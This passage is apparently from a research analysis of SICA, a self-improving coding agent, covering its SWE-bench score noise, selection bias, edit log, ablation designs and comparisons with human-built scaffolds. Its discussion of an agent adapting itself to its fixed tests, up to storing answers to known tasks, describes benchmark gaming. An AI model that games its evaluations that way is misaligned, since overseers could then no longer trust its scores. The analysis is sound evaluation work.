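The fall to 0.27 in round 13 is harder to dismiss. The score dropped 17 points from round 12, about two and a half times the noise expected in a difference between two rounds, and the four previous scores had all been between 0.44 and 0.47. The edit probably did some damage. A slow day at the provider is unlikely to explain the drop, because tasks in that round took only 113 seconds on average.

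Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. To detect a gain of 10 points, one run of each agent is enough on all 500 tasks, but about four are needed on 50 tasks. SICA scored each version only once, so it often had to choose its next editor without enough evidence to tell whether an edit had helped or the score had risen by chance.

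#### The best of sixteen

The 53% is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 16 noisy scores. If 16 equally good versions each had 4.7 points of noise, the top score would be about 8 points above their average through luck alone. The likely exaggeration is somewhat smaller here because SICA's versions were not equally good, and only the later ones had a realistic chance of scoring highest. Luck may explain why version 14 reached 53% when the versions around it mostly scored between 44% and 51%, but it cannot explain why they all did so much better than the starting agent.

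*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies this effect by comparing a system's gain on the tasks used for selection with its gain on held-out tasks, which were used for neither selection nor improvement. In one experiment, a program that searches for better prompts chose between candidates using only 16 examples. Between six and nine candidates tied for first place, and the program kept the earliest one. SICA had many more tasks, and its utility also includes cost and time, so exact ties are unlikely. But a difference in the third decimal place can still decide which version is chosen, even though it is weak evidence of which is better.

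### What happened to utility

The published averages allow a rough estimate of each version's utility, the score by which SICA chose its editors, if one counts the four tests equally and ignores the timeout penalty. The average accuracy of version 0 was 0.4975, which gives:

0.5 × 0.4975 + 0.25 × (1 − 1.91/10) + 0.25 × (1 − 130.2/300) ≈ 0.59

Version 15 has an average accuracy of 0.6325, and its utility works out to about 0.68. Of the 0.086 rise in utility from the starting agent, accuracy accounts for 0.068, speed for 0.013 and cost for 0.005. SWE-bench contributes about half of the rise. The real rise may have been larger, because the starting agent probably lost more utility to timeouts than the last one did.

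Over the run as a whole, the agent improved mostly by giving better answers, though it also became a little faster and cheaper. The formula could have rewarded a version that merely gave up sooner, but that is not what happened overall. If late answers received half credit, some of the apparent gain in accuracy would be due to speed.

Repeating this estimate for every round gives a rough family tree. Version 12 had the highest utility of the first 15 versions, at 0.670, so it probably wrote versions 13, 14 and 15. Version 14 had the best SWE-bench score, but it cost more and took longer, which lowered its utility to 0.657, so it would never have written a new version. The line from the starting agent to version 15 would run through versions 1, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12, and the other eight versions would be side branches.

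The details of this tree are uncertain. For example, versions 1 and 3 differ by only about 0.002, so timeouts could reverse their order. But if the last part of the tree is right, a single edit can change the score a lot. Version 12 edited its own code three times, and the resulting versions scored 0.27, 0.53 and 0.51 on SWE-bench, a spread far larger than the noise in scoring an unchanged agent.

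### One run

The error calculations above apply only to the agents this run produced. They cannot show what a second run from the same starting agent would produce, because the 16 versions are not independent trials. Each version after the first was an edited copy of an earlier one, and the meta-agent making the edits could read about all the earlier versions.

Early ideas also influenced later ones. Robeyns and colleagues describe an agent that fixated on caching open files, which made its later suggestions worse. They expect this path dependence to make results vary more from run to run. The project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists reducing this variance as future work.

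Experiments on another kind of self-improving agent support the concern. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites and store lessons from earlier tasks in a memory. Each system went through the whole sequence of tasks three times. Adding the memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in 11 of these by more than half. The lessons an agent stores depend on how its earlier tasks turned out, so a little luck at the start can influence everything that follows. SICA changes its code instead of a memory, but each of its edits also builds on earlier ones.

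The run might therefore have passed 53% if it had begun with a better idea, or stayed near 17% if it had begun with a worse one. The published run shows that a large gain is possible, but not how often SICA would achieve one or what average gain a user should expect for $7,000. Three runs would have cost about $21,000 and still given only a rough idea of how much the results vary.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* adds that researchers need to reproduce the whole path of changes, because repeating only the final measurement is not enough. Another laboratory could run version 14 on the same tasks and get 53% again even if the agent had adapted itself to those tasks.

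### No held-out tasks

The run used the same 100 public tasks to identify what to improve, choose which version made the next edit and measure the final result, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* cites the risk of adapting to a fixed benchmark as one reason to look for methods that choose edits without scoring every candidate.

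SICA could have fitted itself to its tests in two ways. The selection rule could have favoured versions that got lucky on these particular tasks. With only 16 candidates, this should add a few points, as the best-of-16 calculation shows. The meta-agent could also have read the logs of failed tasks and designed tools for them, an effect with no such simple limit. In the extreme case, an edit would store the answers to known tasks. The edits that Robeyns and colleagues list are general tools for editing and navigation, which should be useful on other Python projects.

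It is less clear whether the improvements would help with other languages. All the SWE-bench tasks are in Python, as were most of the home-made ones, and Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the symbol locator may have benefited from this. The file-editing test used the same projects as SWE-bench, so it is not an independent check on whether the improvements generalise.

Gains on one coding benchmark do not always carry over to another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports results for a scaffold that another self-improving system, HGM, had developed on the Polyglot benchmark. The scaffold scored 3.4 points lower on SWE-bench Pro than before its self-improvement, and 1.6 points higher on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so they show no clear benefit outside the original benchmark. The paper's own system improved on both, so transfer is possible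 but needs testing.

A first test of SICA on new tasks would have been fairly cheap. SWE-bench Verified contains 450 tasks that the run never used. At the average cost per task, scoring versions 0 and 15 on all of them would have cost about $1,600, or perhaps more, since SWE-bench tasks probably cost more than average. This would have reduced the margin of error on the gain from about 17 points to 6. Even 50 new tasks, for around $180, could have shown whether most of a 34-point improvement carried over.

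## Tools or reasoning: the edit log and the test on maths and science questions

The main run's scores show that SICA got better at fixing Python projects, but not why. Better tools would help the base model work faster and make fewer mistakes on tasks it could already do, while better reasoning would let the agent solve problems that had been too hard for it. SICA's record of its own edits points mostly to tools. A second run, on maths and science questions, tested the agent where tools matter less.

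### What the edits do

Robeyns and colleagues list 14 edits from the main run, numbered by round. The list has no entry for round 15.

Seven of the edits changed how SICA edits files. In round 1, it wrote Smart Editor, a tool that picks an editing method to suit the change. It added a quicker way to overwrite files in round 2 and gave Smart Editor better diff-based methods in round 3. In round 6, it added a component that standardises the model's input before the editor uses it. In rounds 8 and 13, it reduced the number of unchanged lines shown around each change in a diff, so that the model has less to read. In round 11, it set a 100-kilobyte threshold above which files are handled differently.

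To edit a file with a diff, the model writes only the lines that change and a few lines around them. The tool then finds that passage and replaces it. Suppose the model has to change one line in a 2,000-line file, each line takes 10 tokens, and the model writes 70 tokens per second. Overwriting the file takes 20,000 tokens and 286 seconds, almost all of SICA's five-minute limit. A diff with three unchanged lines on each side takes about 80 tokens and just over a second. The average file in a SWE-bench project has only about 150 lines, so a diff usually saves about 20 seconds per edit, but the savings add up if an agent edits several files or edits the same file more than once.

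Diffs can fail in ways that overwriting a file cannot. If the model gets a space wrong when quoting the old text, the tool may not find the passage, and if the same lines occur twice, it may change the wrong ones. This is probably why SICA also worked on the format of the input and on checking the results. The edit in round 7 tracks the state of files, which should help the agent notice when a change has not been applied as intended. Round 4 simplified the tests for DiffVerifier, an existing component. These checks concern whether the file changed correctly and can't establish whether the change fixes the reported fault.

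Four edits concern code search. The tool from round 5 uses ripgrep, a fast text search program, to extract and summarise relevant code. Text search is imprecise, so a search for a function called "load" also finds comments that mention loading, every call to the function, and longer names that contain the word.

The symbol locator from round 9 uses an abstract syntax tree instead. A parser represents the program's structure as a tree, with separate nodes for things like function definitions, calls and assignments. The locator can then find the node that defines "load" and return its position, ignoring places that only use the name. But it may have to parse many files, since an average SWE-bench project has about 3,000.

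In round 12, SICA combined the two methods, using ripgrep to find where a name appears and the syntax tree to identify which of those places are definitions. In round 14, it reduced the work further by parsing only the relevant parts of a file. If two classes define a function called "save", the tree shows both definitions, but the agent still has to work out which one a particular call uses.

The remaining edit, in round 10, made the main agent recognise file-editing tasks and route them differently. It looks more like an adaptation to the benchmarks than the other edits do, because one of the four tests consisted entirely of file-editing tasks.

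None of the 14 edits adds a general method of reasoning, such as drafting several repairs and comparing them, or looking for objections to a proposed answer. SICA could have added one, since the starting agent had no advanced reasoning structures, but the choice of tests pushed it towards tools. Two of the four tests directly measured file editing and symbol finding, and every edit on the list serves one of those two skills. The utility formula also rewarded speed and low cost, and extra reasoning tends to make an agent slower and more expensive.

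### Matching the edits to the scores

A new version often descends from one older than the version just before it, so comparing those two versions' scores can give a misleading picture of the edit. The table therefore also gives the SWE-bench score of the version that probably made each edit, judging by the rough utility estimates for the main run.

| Round | Edit | Purpose | Previous version | Probable editor | New version |
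|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart Editor | Editing | 0.17 | 0.17 (version 0) | 0.14 |
| 2 | Quick overwrite tool | Editing | 0.14 | 0.14 (version 1) | 0.17 |
| 3 | Diff-based Smart Editor | Editing | 0.17 | 0.14 (version 1) | 0.22 |
| 4 | Simpler DiffVerifier tests | Checking | 0.22 | 0.22 (version 3) | 0.38 |
| 5 | Code context summariser | Search | 0.38 | 0.22 (version 3) | 0.30 |
| 6 | Input normaliser | Editing | 0.30 | 0.22 (version 3) | 0.37 |
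| 7 | File state tracking | Checking | 0.37 | 0.37 (version 6) | 0.33 |
| 8 | Shorter diffs | Editing | 0.33 | 0.37 (version 6) | 0.27 |
| 9 | Syntax-tree symbol locator | Search | 0.27 | 0.37 (version 6) | 0.47 |
| 10 | Routing of file-editing tasks | Routing | 0.47 | 0.47 (version 9) | 0.46 |
| 11 | File size threshold | Editing | 0.46 | 0.46 (version 10) | 0.44 |
| 12 | Hybrid symbol locator | Search | 0.44 | 0.46 (version 10) | 0.44 |
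| 13 | Context-sensitive diffs | Editing | 0.44 | 0.44 (version 12) | 0.27 |
| 14 | Faster hybrid locator | Search | 0.27 | 0.44 (version 12) | 0.53 |
| 15 | Not listed | Unknown | 0.53 | 0.44 (version 12) | 0.51 |

The symbol locator from round 9 has the strongest evidence of a real effect, at least on the symbol-finding test, where the correct answer is exactly what the tool returns. Six of the seven versions from round 9 onwards scored higher on that test than all nine earlier versions, so the rise does not depend on a single lucky round.

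The locator's effect on SWE-bench is less certain. The score rose 20 points in round 9, but version 9 was probably an edited copy of version 6 and scored only 10 points higher than it. That gain could be partly or wholly noise, although the next three versions kept most of it. Later refinements of the locator didn't raise the symbol-finding score, which was 0.41 in version 10, 0.38 with the hybrid locator in version 12 and 0.34 with the faster one in version 14.

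The edits in the log may not explain the changes in score that followed them. In round 4, the SWE-bench score rose from 0.22 to 0.38, yet the logged edit only simplified some tests of SICA's own code. The agent doesn't use those tests to solve benchmark tasks, so simplifying them should not help it repair other people's projects. The average cost per task also rose by 47%, from $1.84 to $2.70, which suggests that the agent was working differently. The edit may have included changes that its short description leaves out, or something outside the agent may have changed, such as the model provider's service.

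Another possible explanation is that version 3 was better than its SWE-bench score of 0.22. Versions 4, 5 and 6 all seem to be edited copies of it, and although their edits are unrelated, all three beat it, with an average of 0.35. If so, the diff-based editing added in round 3 may explain part of the jump in round 4. Version 3 would have needed quite bad luck, though, since the 13-point gap is about two and a half times the expected noise in this comparison. Luck and an unrecorded change could both have contributed.

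The edit logged in round 13 plausibly explains the fall from 0.44 to 0.27. It shortened the diffs that the model reads, and a model given less of the surrounding code is more likely to miss a mistake. The file-editing score also fell, from 0.91 to 0.86. Versions 14 and 15, which probably came from version 12 and so lacked this edit, did much better. This is close to an experiment that adds an edit and then removes it, except that versions 14 and 15 also had changes of their own. It also doesn't show whether shortening the diffs was a bad idea or the code for doing so had a bug.

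The stated purpose of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. The log lists lower token use as an aim of the edits in rounds 2, 8 and 13, but each new version used more tokens per task than the version that probably made the edit. The edits may still have saved some tokens while the agent used more elsewhere.

### What would show cause

Measuring what an edit contributed would require removing it and scoring the agent again, which Robeyns and colleagues did not do. If the family tree is right, version 14 contains seven of the logged edits, those from rounds 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 14. A researcher could score the full version and seven copies, each with one edit missing. Four runs of each on the 50 SWE-bench tasks would be about enough to detect a 10-point difference. At version 14's average of $2.20 per task, the whole test would cost about $3,500, half the cost of the main run.

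Removing edits one at a time may not show how much each one matters. The hybrid locator replaced or extended the one from round 9, so removing either alone might make little difference even if symbol location mattered a lot. An edit can also affect parts of the agent that it does not touch, if they rely on the output of the code it changes. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of methods for editing scaffolds automatically, warns that faults can spread beyond the edited module in this way.

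Removing whole groups of tools would be a cheaper and more informative way to test whether the gains came from tools or reasoning. One copy of the agent would lose all the new editing tools, another all the new search tools, and a third both. With the full version, that makes four agents, and running each four times would cost about $1,800 in total. This design would show whether each group helped only in combination with the other, in which case separate removals alone would count the same gain twice.

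SICA's stored logs could have provided some evidence with little extra work. If version 9 solved new SWE-bench tasks without calling the symbol locator, the locator can hardly have been the reason. Later projects use such logs more systematically. *Self-Harness* (2026) compares logs from before and after the edits it accepts to see how the agent's behaviour changed. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the agent predict which tasks each edit will help or harm. The system tests the prediction in the next round and reverts edits that make things worse. A correct prediction is not proof, but it is less likely to happen by chance than a rise in the total score.

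### The run on maths and science questions

In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues replaced the coding tests with AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Neither test includes a software project, so editing tools and symbol locators are of almost no use.

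The run went from the starting agent to round 9. SICA made different edits for different tests. The results chart labels five edits: a geometry specialist, an independent maths verifier, a symbolic calculator, a cross-validator for maths and a component for systematic mathematical reasoning. All five names refer to mathematics, although half of the benchmark was science and a high average over the two tests would have required progress on both.

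The symbolic calculator uses SymPy, a Python library that does algebra exactly. It can keep the square root of 2 as a symbol instead of rounding it to 1.414, and solve equations or simplify expressions without arithmetic slips. This suits AIME, where an answer that is off by one gets no credit. The starting agent could already run Python from the command line, and the project's list of required packages includes SymPy, so the new tool mainly made an existing ability easier to use.

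The starting agent averaged 76% across the two tests, and Robeyns and colleagues describe the benefit of the later edits as marginal. Their chart, titled "AIME and GPQA Show Little Improvement", plots the results with 95% intervals on a scale marked from 65% to 80%. One line shows each version's average accuracy, and another shows the best average so far. The second line cannot fall, so it would probably show some progress even if no edit had helped.

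Any apparent progress due to chance would come mostly from AIME, which has only 30 questions a year. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which compares models from several developers, gives o3-mini at high effort 88.0% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs, compared with only 0.6 on GPQA Diamond. If SICA's scores were equally noisy, its average over the two tests would have a standard deviation of almost 3 points. The best of ten equally good versions would then score about 4 points above its true level by luck. A marginal gain is therefore weak evidence that any of the edits worked.

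### Why the edits helped so little

Robeyns and colleagues call the result saturation, meaning that a scaffold adds little when the models inside it already do well alone. They point out that o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond when set to high reasoning effort, which makes it work through a problem at greater length before it answers. Those scores average 83%, so the agent that contained o3-mini did 7 points worse than o3-mini alone.

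The gap depends on which figures are used. OpenAI (2025) gave 83.6% and 77.0% in its announcement of o3-mini, while a later OpenAI chart gives 87.3% and 77.0%. These figures put the gap between 4 and 7 points. AIME scores are noisy enough that a gap at the lower end could be due to chance.

"Little room to improve" fairly describes the models but not the tests, on which the starting agent was 24 points short of a perfect score. OpenAI's later chart shows newer models reaching 95% to 99% on AIME 2024 with tools. SICA could also have gained several points if its main agent had passed every question to o3-mini at high effort and submitted the reply unchanged. The edits apparently did not achieve even that. This is a worse result for SICA than saturation suggests, because a scaffold that does no harm should be easier to find than one that helps.

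Evidence from other models does support the idea that tools lose value as a model's own reasoning improves. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for two OpenAI models with and without tools, at three levels of effort. These are the scores of the larger model:

| Reasoning effort | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2024, with tools | GPQA Diamond, no tools | GPQA Diamond, with tools |
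|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 56.3% | 75.4% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 80.4% | 87.9% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| High | 95.8% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

On AIME, tools added 19 points at low effort and less than one point at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, they added a point or less at every effort level, including those where the model had much room to improve. SICA's new maths tools could therefore have worked well and still made little difference to the science half of its average.

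Robeyns and colleagues found a more specific reason in the logs. In many attempts, the main agent handed the question to the sub-agent that runs on o3-mini and did not use the rest of the system. This would explain why new tools had so little effect, but not why the starting agent did worse than o3-mini alone, since pure delegation should have given the same score.

The difference may come from the effort setting. Robeyns and colleagues compare SICA with o3-mini at high effort but do not say which level the sub-agent used. According to OpenAI, o3-mini at medium effort matches its older model o1 on these two tests. The Phi-4 report gives o1 74.6% on AIME 2024 and 76.7% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 75.7%, which is almost exactly SICA's starting score. If the sub-agent ran at medium effort, the scaffold may not have lowered the model's score.

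The published log of SICA's work on a maths problem loosely fits this explanation. Its three calls to o3-mini took between 5 and 12 seconds each, and OpenAI reports that o3-mini took 7.7 seconds on average to respond in a comparison at medium effort. But one log is weak evidence about the whole run, and o3-mini would also answer an easy question quickly at high effort.

Robeyns and colleagues also suspect that some of SICA's edits did harm. In rounds 4 and 6, SICA added what they call crude components meant to induce reasoning. They think these may interrupt the chain of thought of a model like o3-mini, which has already learned to reason in training. This could explain a drop in those rounds but not the starting score, because the starting agent didn't have them yet.

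Whether such a component can interrupt o3-mini depends on where it sits in the scaffold. Instructions in the prompt could make the model follow a less suitable procedure than its own. Splitting a problem into parts could also leave it without information it needs. A verifier that runs after o3-mini has replied can't interfere in these ways, but it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This is a real risk when the verifier is weaker at maths than o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in SICA, scored only 55.3% on AIME 2024 in the Phi-4 report.

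A few tests could distinguish between these explanations. The simplest is to give the same questions to o3-mini alone, at the sub-agent's effort setting. A score near 76% would mean that the starting scaffold neither helped nor hurt. If o3-mini alone scored clearly higher, the next step would be to compare the o3-mini replies in SICA's logs with the answers SICA submitted. If many replies were correct but the submitted answers were wrong, the manager or verifier would probably be causing the errors. If the replies were worse than those of o3-mini alone, the prompts would be the likely cause, and someone could remove the components from rounds 4 and 6 and test again.

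To test for saturation, researchers would need a setting with more room for improvement. One option, included in the project's list of future work on Ecosyste.ms, is to use a stronger model to build a scaffold for a weaker one. Another is a harder test such as HLE, a set of very difficult questions on which tools raised the larger gpt-oss model's score from 14.9% to 19.0% even at high effort. Saturation would be a good explanation if SICA's edits helped on HLE but not on AIME. If they helped on neither, the more likely explanation would be that SICA can't improve reasoning at all.

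Robeyns and colleagues hope that future work will train models together with their scaffolds, which would make better use of both. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives this idea some support in *Components of A Coding Agent*, where he writes that training a model for a particular scaffold usually helps and cites OpenAI's separate GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex models. SICA never changes its models' weights, so it cannot get past saturation this way.

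### Can better tools improve reasoning?

On this evidence, SICA mainly improved its tools. The edits in the main run all concern files and code search, and scores rose much more on SWE-bench, where those skills matter, than on LiveCodeBench. For tests that required reasoning, SICA wrote components meant to provide it, but they helped little or not at all.

One could reply that this separates tools from reasoning too sharply, because better tools give a model more opportunity to reason. An agent that no longer spends four minutes rewriting a file can use the time to consider a second explanation of the fault. Accurate search also gives it the right code to reason about. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes a model debugging by reasoning about a possible cause, calling a tool to look at the code, and following the function calls back towards the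 source of the problem.

The gpt-oss results show that more reasoning can raise a SWE-bench score. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the larger model's score from 47.9% to 62.4% and the smaller model's from 37.4% to 60.7%. So SICA's tools could have helped partly by letting the model reason more, and the rise in its SWE-bench score doesn't rule this out.

If that happened, later versions should have written more reasoning per task. The published averages do not separate reasoning from other text. The later versions probably wrote less overall, but an agent that stops rewriting whole files could write less and still reason more. The stored logs would show whether reasoning increased. A stricter test would give the starting agent more time and money for each task, but no new tools. If it caught up with version 14, the tools mostly saved time. If it remained far behind,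 they helped the model in some other way, perhaps by showing it better information or preventing faulty edits.

Even if the reply is right, it concerns how much of its ability a model gets to use, and does not show that the scaffold let the model solve problems beyond that ability. Yang and colleagues looked for such cases in agents that had edited their own scaffolds, across eight programming languages and three base models. Many of the gains came from preventing mistakes, such as submitting code that did not compile or changing a test file that the grader also needed to change. Among the failures they could classify, they found no repair beyond what the base model could have produced without the new scaffold. The largest class of failures, 38.7%, was patches that ran properly but did not fix the fault, and the study's method did not try to match these to a particular remedy.

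They also found no gain on Python, the language of nearly all SICA's coding tasks, with any of the three models. Their starting scaffold had just one tool, for running shell commands, but the newer models rarely made the Python mistakes that the edits could prevent. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with a core of only about 100 lines, now scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026). SICA's large gain on Python may therefore have depended on a model that needed more help with tools, and on a starting agent and time limit that made the lack of tools a serious handicap.

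## The same model in scaffolds built by people

Before SICA appeared, other developers had tested its base model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, on SWE-bench Verified in scaffolds they had written by hand. SICA's starting agent, at 17%, scored far below those scaffolds, and its best version, at 53%, scored about the same as them.

### Anthropic's two tools

Anthropic reported a score of 49% on the full set of 500 tasks when it released the model, four points above the previous best result. Its scaffold consisted of a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The engineers kept the scaffold small so that the model could decide how to approach each problem.

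The suggested order of work in the prompt for Anthropic's agent is much the same as in the prompt for SICA's coding sub-agent, so differences in the instructions probably explain little of the 32-point gap between Anthropic's agent and SICA's starting agent.

The editing tools differed much more. Anthropic's engineers tried several methods and found string replacement the most reliable. The model writes the exact text to replace, followed by the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If the model tries to replace "return total" in a file that has two such lines, the tool returns an error, and the model has to try again with enough of the surrounding code to identify the right one.

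SICA's starting agent could overwrite a whole file or edit it with a shell command. Shell commands are quick but can fail silently. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, give the example of sed, a standard text-editing command, which reports success even when it finds nothing to replace. An agent can then test its repair without knowing that the file never changed.

Anthropic let each attempt continue until the model decided it was finished or the text exceeded 200,000 tokens. Many successful attempts took hundreds of turns. Under SICA's five-minute limit, a 200-turn attempt would average 1.5 seconds per turn, including any tests, so SICA could not have completed attempts like these, however good its tools were.

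### OpenHands and its 53%

On 1 November 2024, *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) reported 53% with the same model. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that works by running Python code and shell commands. For this version, its developers switched to the new Claude model, adopted a more precise format for tool calls and made it easier for the agent to move between folders.

OpenHands and Anthropic's agent were nearly the same program. Ganhotra, in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found that OpenHands had copied Anthropic's edit tool, including its code, and almost all of the prompt. OpenHands added a short general instruction and described the shell tool differently. Its prompt also mistakenly named two locations for the project, one of which did not exist. The logs show the model looking for the missing folder in several attempts.

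Even so, the two agents often solved different tasks. Both solved 205, OpenHands alone solved 60, and Anthropic's agent alone solved 40. In a paired comparison, OpenHands leads by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 8, so the lead could be almost entirely luck.

Between them, the two agents solved 305 tasks, or 61%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore produce a correct repair for more tasks than either agent solved in a single attempt, and a score of 53% is well within its ability.

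A Princeton University leaderboard lists a cheaper run of the same model, which scored 38% for a total of $67.09. The scores on that page imply 500 tasks, so each task cost about 13 cents. SICA's starting agent spent an average of $1.91 per task across its four tests, but its success rate on its SWE-bench tasks was less than half as high, so its lower score was evidently not due to spending too little.

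### How the conditions differed

| Agent | Tasks | Score | Limits on each attempt | Main way to edit files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, version 0 | 50 | 17% | 300 seconds, $10 | Overwriting the whole file |
| SICA, version 14 | 50 | 53% | 300 seconds, $10 | Tools that SICA wrote |
| Anthropic | 500 | 49% | 200,000 tokens of text | String replacement |
| OpenHands | 500 | 53% | No five-minute limit reported | String replacement |

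SICA's scores are much less certain because they come from fewer tasks, but the starting agent still scored clearly below the others. The Wilson interval for its 17% on 50 tasks runs from about 9% to 30%, below all three scores from scaffolds built by people. The interval for version 14, about 40% to 66%, includes both 49% and 53%.

SICA's 50 tasks may also have been easier or harder than average. Almost half of the full benchmark, 231 tasks, comes from the web framework Django, according to figures Willison published. A random sample of 50 would contain about 23 Django tasks on average, but could easily have 17 or 29. The results for Anthropic's agent and OpenHands are public, so anyone who can recover the list of SICA's tasks could check for free how both did on the same ones. That would remove most of the uncertainty about the choice of tasks.

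The models differed slightly too, because only SICA could also call o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Any effect from this should have helped SICA, so it can't explain the low starting score.

### What the time limit explains

In the revised version of their paper, Robeyns and colleagues added an important caution about short timeouts. A model that could produce the right repair gets no credit on SWE-bench if the agent runs out of time before writing the repair to the file.

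The starting agent's average time of 130 seconds doesn't show whether timeouts on SWE-bench were rare or almost universal, because the average includes many shorter tasks from the other tests. If SICA ran about 200 tasks per round, all 50 SWE-bench attempts could have hit the 300-second limit as long as the other 150 tasks averaged about 74 seconds. Counting the timeouts in SICA's archive for versions 0 and 14 would show how much the limit mattered.

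Some evidence suggests that faster editing doesn't explain all of SICA's gains. When the SWE-bench score jumped in round 4, the average time per task rose from 127 to 148 seconds. If SICA had only learned to finish the same work sooner, the average should have fallen, although the extra time could have gone into the other tests.

Timeouts probably don't explain the whole gap between SICA's starting agent and Anthropic's. Even if SICA gave only half credit for late answers, the starting agent solved at most 17 of its 50 tasks (34%), still 15 points below Anthropic's result. But it might have solved more with extra time, because the limit also cut off attempts that did not yet have a correct repair.

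### Recovery, speed or a better design

SICA's improvement could mean that it recovered performance the model was already capable of, that it became a better agent under tight limits, or that it found better designs than people had built. The first two can both be true, and the published numbers support them to different degrees.

There is a strong case that SICA mostly recovered performance the model could already reach in a scaffold built by people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about half of the benchmark with two simple tools, and SICA's best version also solved about half of its tasks. To get there, SICA built editing tools that did much the same job as the one Anthropic had supplied from the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another agent that edits its own code, reached 50% with the same model. Similar scores from different scaffolds are what we would expect if the model mostly determined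 how high the score could go.

Recovering lost performance is still an achievement. SICA found a remedy by reading its own results, although nobody had given it Anthropic's edit tool or told it that editing was the problem. But a developer who already had a good scaffold could not expect a gain close to 36 points from the same method.

SICA also became better at working within its limits. Versions 0 and 14 had the same tasks and five-minute limit, and the difference between their scores is too large to be luck. Anthropic's agent would probably score below 49% with that limit, because many of its successful attempts were long. Version 14 may therefore be the better agent for quick work. Testing Anthropic's agent under SICA's limits would show whether it is, and would be fairer than comparing the published scores.

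There is little evidence that SICA went beyond human designs. Its best score equals that of OpenHands and is the highest of 16 noisy results. OpenHands was only third on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by late December 2024, as Ganhotra records, though little or nothing had been published about how the two agents above it worked. In April 2025, the month SICA's paper appeared, Wang (2025) reported a score of 60.6% for OpenHands in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, a post about runs with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

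#### A run that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would run versions 0 and 14 on all 500 tasks without the five-minute limit. Both agents would use the original models, and the tester would report results on the 50 tasks from SICA's main run separately, because SICA had already adapted to those.

If version 0 rose to around 45% and version 14 stayed near 50%, the time limit would explain most of the published gain. If version 0 stayed near 20%, SICA's tools must have done more than save time. A score above 60% for version 14 would be the first good evidence that its design is better than Anthropic's or OpenHands'. A paired comparison on 500 tasks would have a margin of error of about 4 points if the two agents disagreed on as many tasks as Anthropic's agent and OpenHands did, and a wider one if they disagreed on more.

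Based on average costs in the main run, the experiment would take about $2,100 in model fees. Longer attempts would raise the total, up to about $10,000 if the tester kept the $10 limit per attempt. Adding Anthropic's scaffold with and without the five-minute limit would also show how much that limit reduces a good scaffold's performance.

### What newer models changed

Newer models have raised scores almost as much as SICA did, with hardly any change to Anthropic's scaffold. In September 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over ten trials on all 500 tasks. That is 28 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 11 months earlier. Both models had a shell tool and a string-replacement tool.

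Anthropic also added a prompt instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and have the model write its own tests first. SICA's utility formula encourages nearly the opposite, because it rewards an agent for finishing quickly. An agent that followed Anthropic's advice would usually run out of time under SICA's rules.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also show how much the scaffold matters when the model is strong:

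| Scaffold | Score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent: shell commands only | 70.6% |
| Live-SWE-agent: shell commands and tools the agent writes | 75.4% |
| Anthropic: shell and edit tools | 77.2% |
| Anthropic: several attempts, with a model choosing the best | 82.0% |

The three scaffolds that make one attempt score within 7 points of each other. Anthropic reached 82.0% by running several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke the project's visible tests, and using a separate model to choose among the rest. This raises the score by using more computing power on each task, which SICA's formula would have penalised.

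These scores and the older results suggest that a bad scaffold can lower a model's score far more than an excellent scaffold can improve on a decent one. SICA's starting agent scored about 32 points below a simple scaffold for the same model, while OpenHands scored only 4 points above it. SICA made most of its progress in the range where progress is easiest.

A weak scaffold or tight limits can also distort the results of professional testers. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, then retested important models and found that their scores improved significantly. Epoch AI now gives models a shell tool and two kinds of editing tool, and sets token limits so high that models rarely reach them unless they get stuck in a loop. Because it made all these changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came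 from better tools and how much from looser limits. SICA's early gains are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Live-SWE-agent: new tools for each task

SICA changes its scaffold between rounds and then uses the same version for every task. Xia and colleagues designed Live-SWE-agent to write tools while it works on a single task. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, which can only run shell commands, with a prompt that allows it to write scripts to help itself. After each step, it gets a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would be useful. The loop that runs the agent never changes, so its self-editing is much narrower than SICA's.

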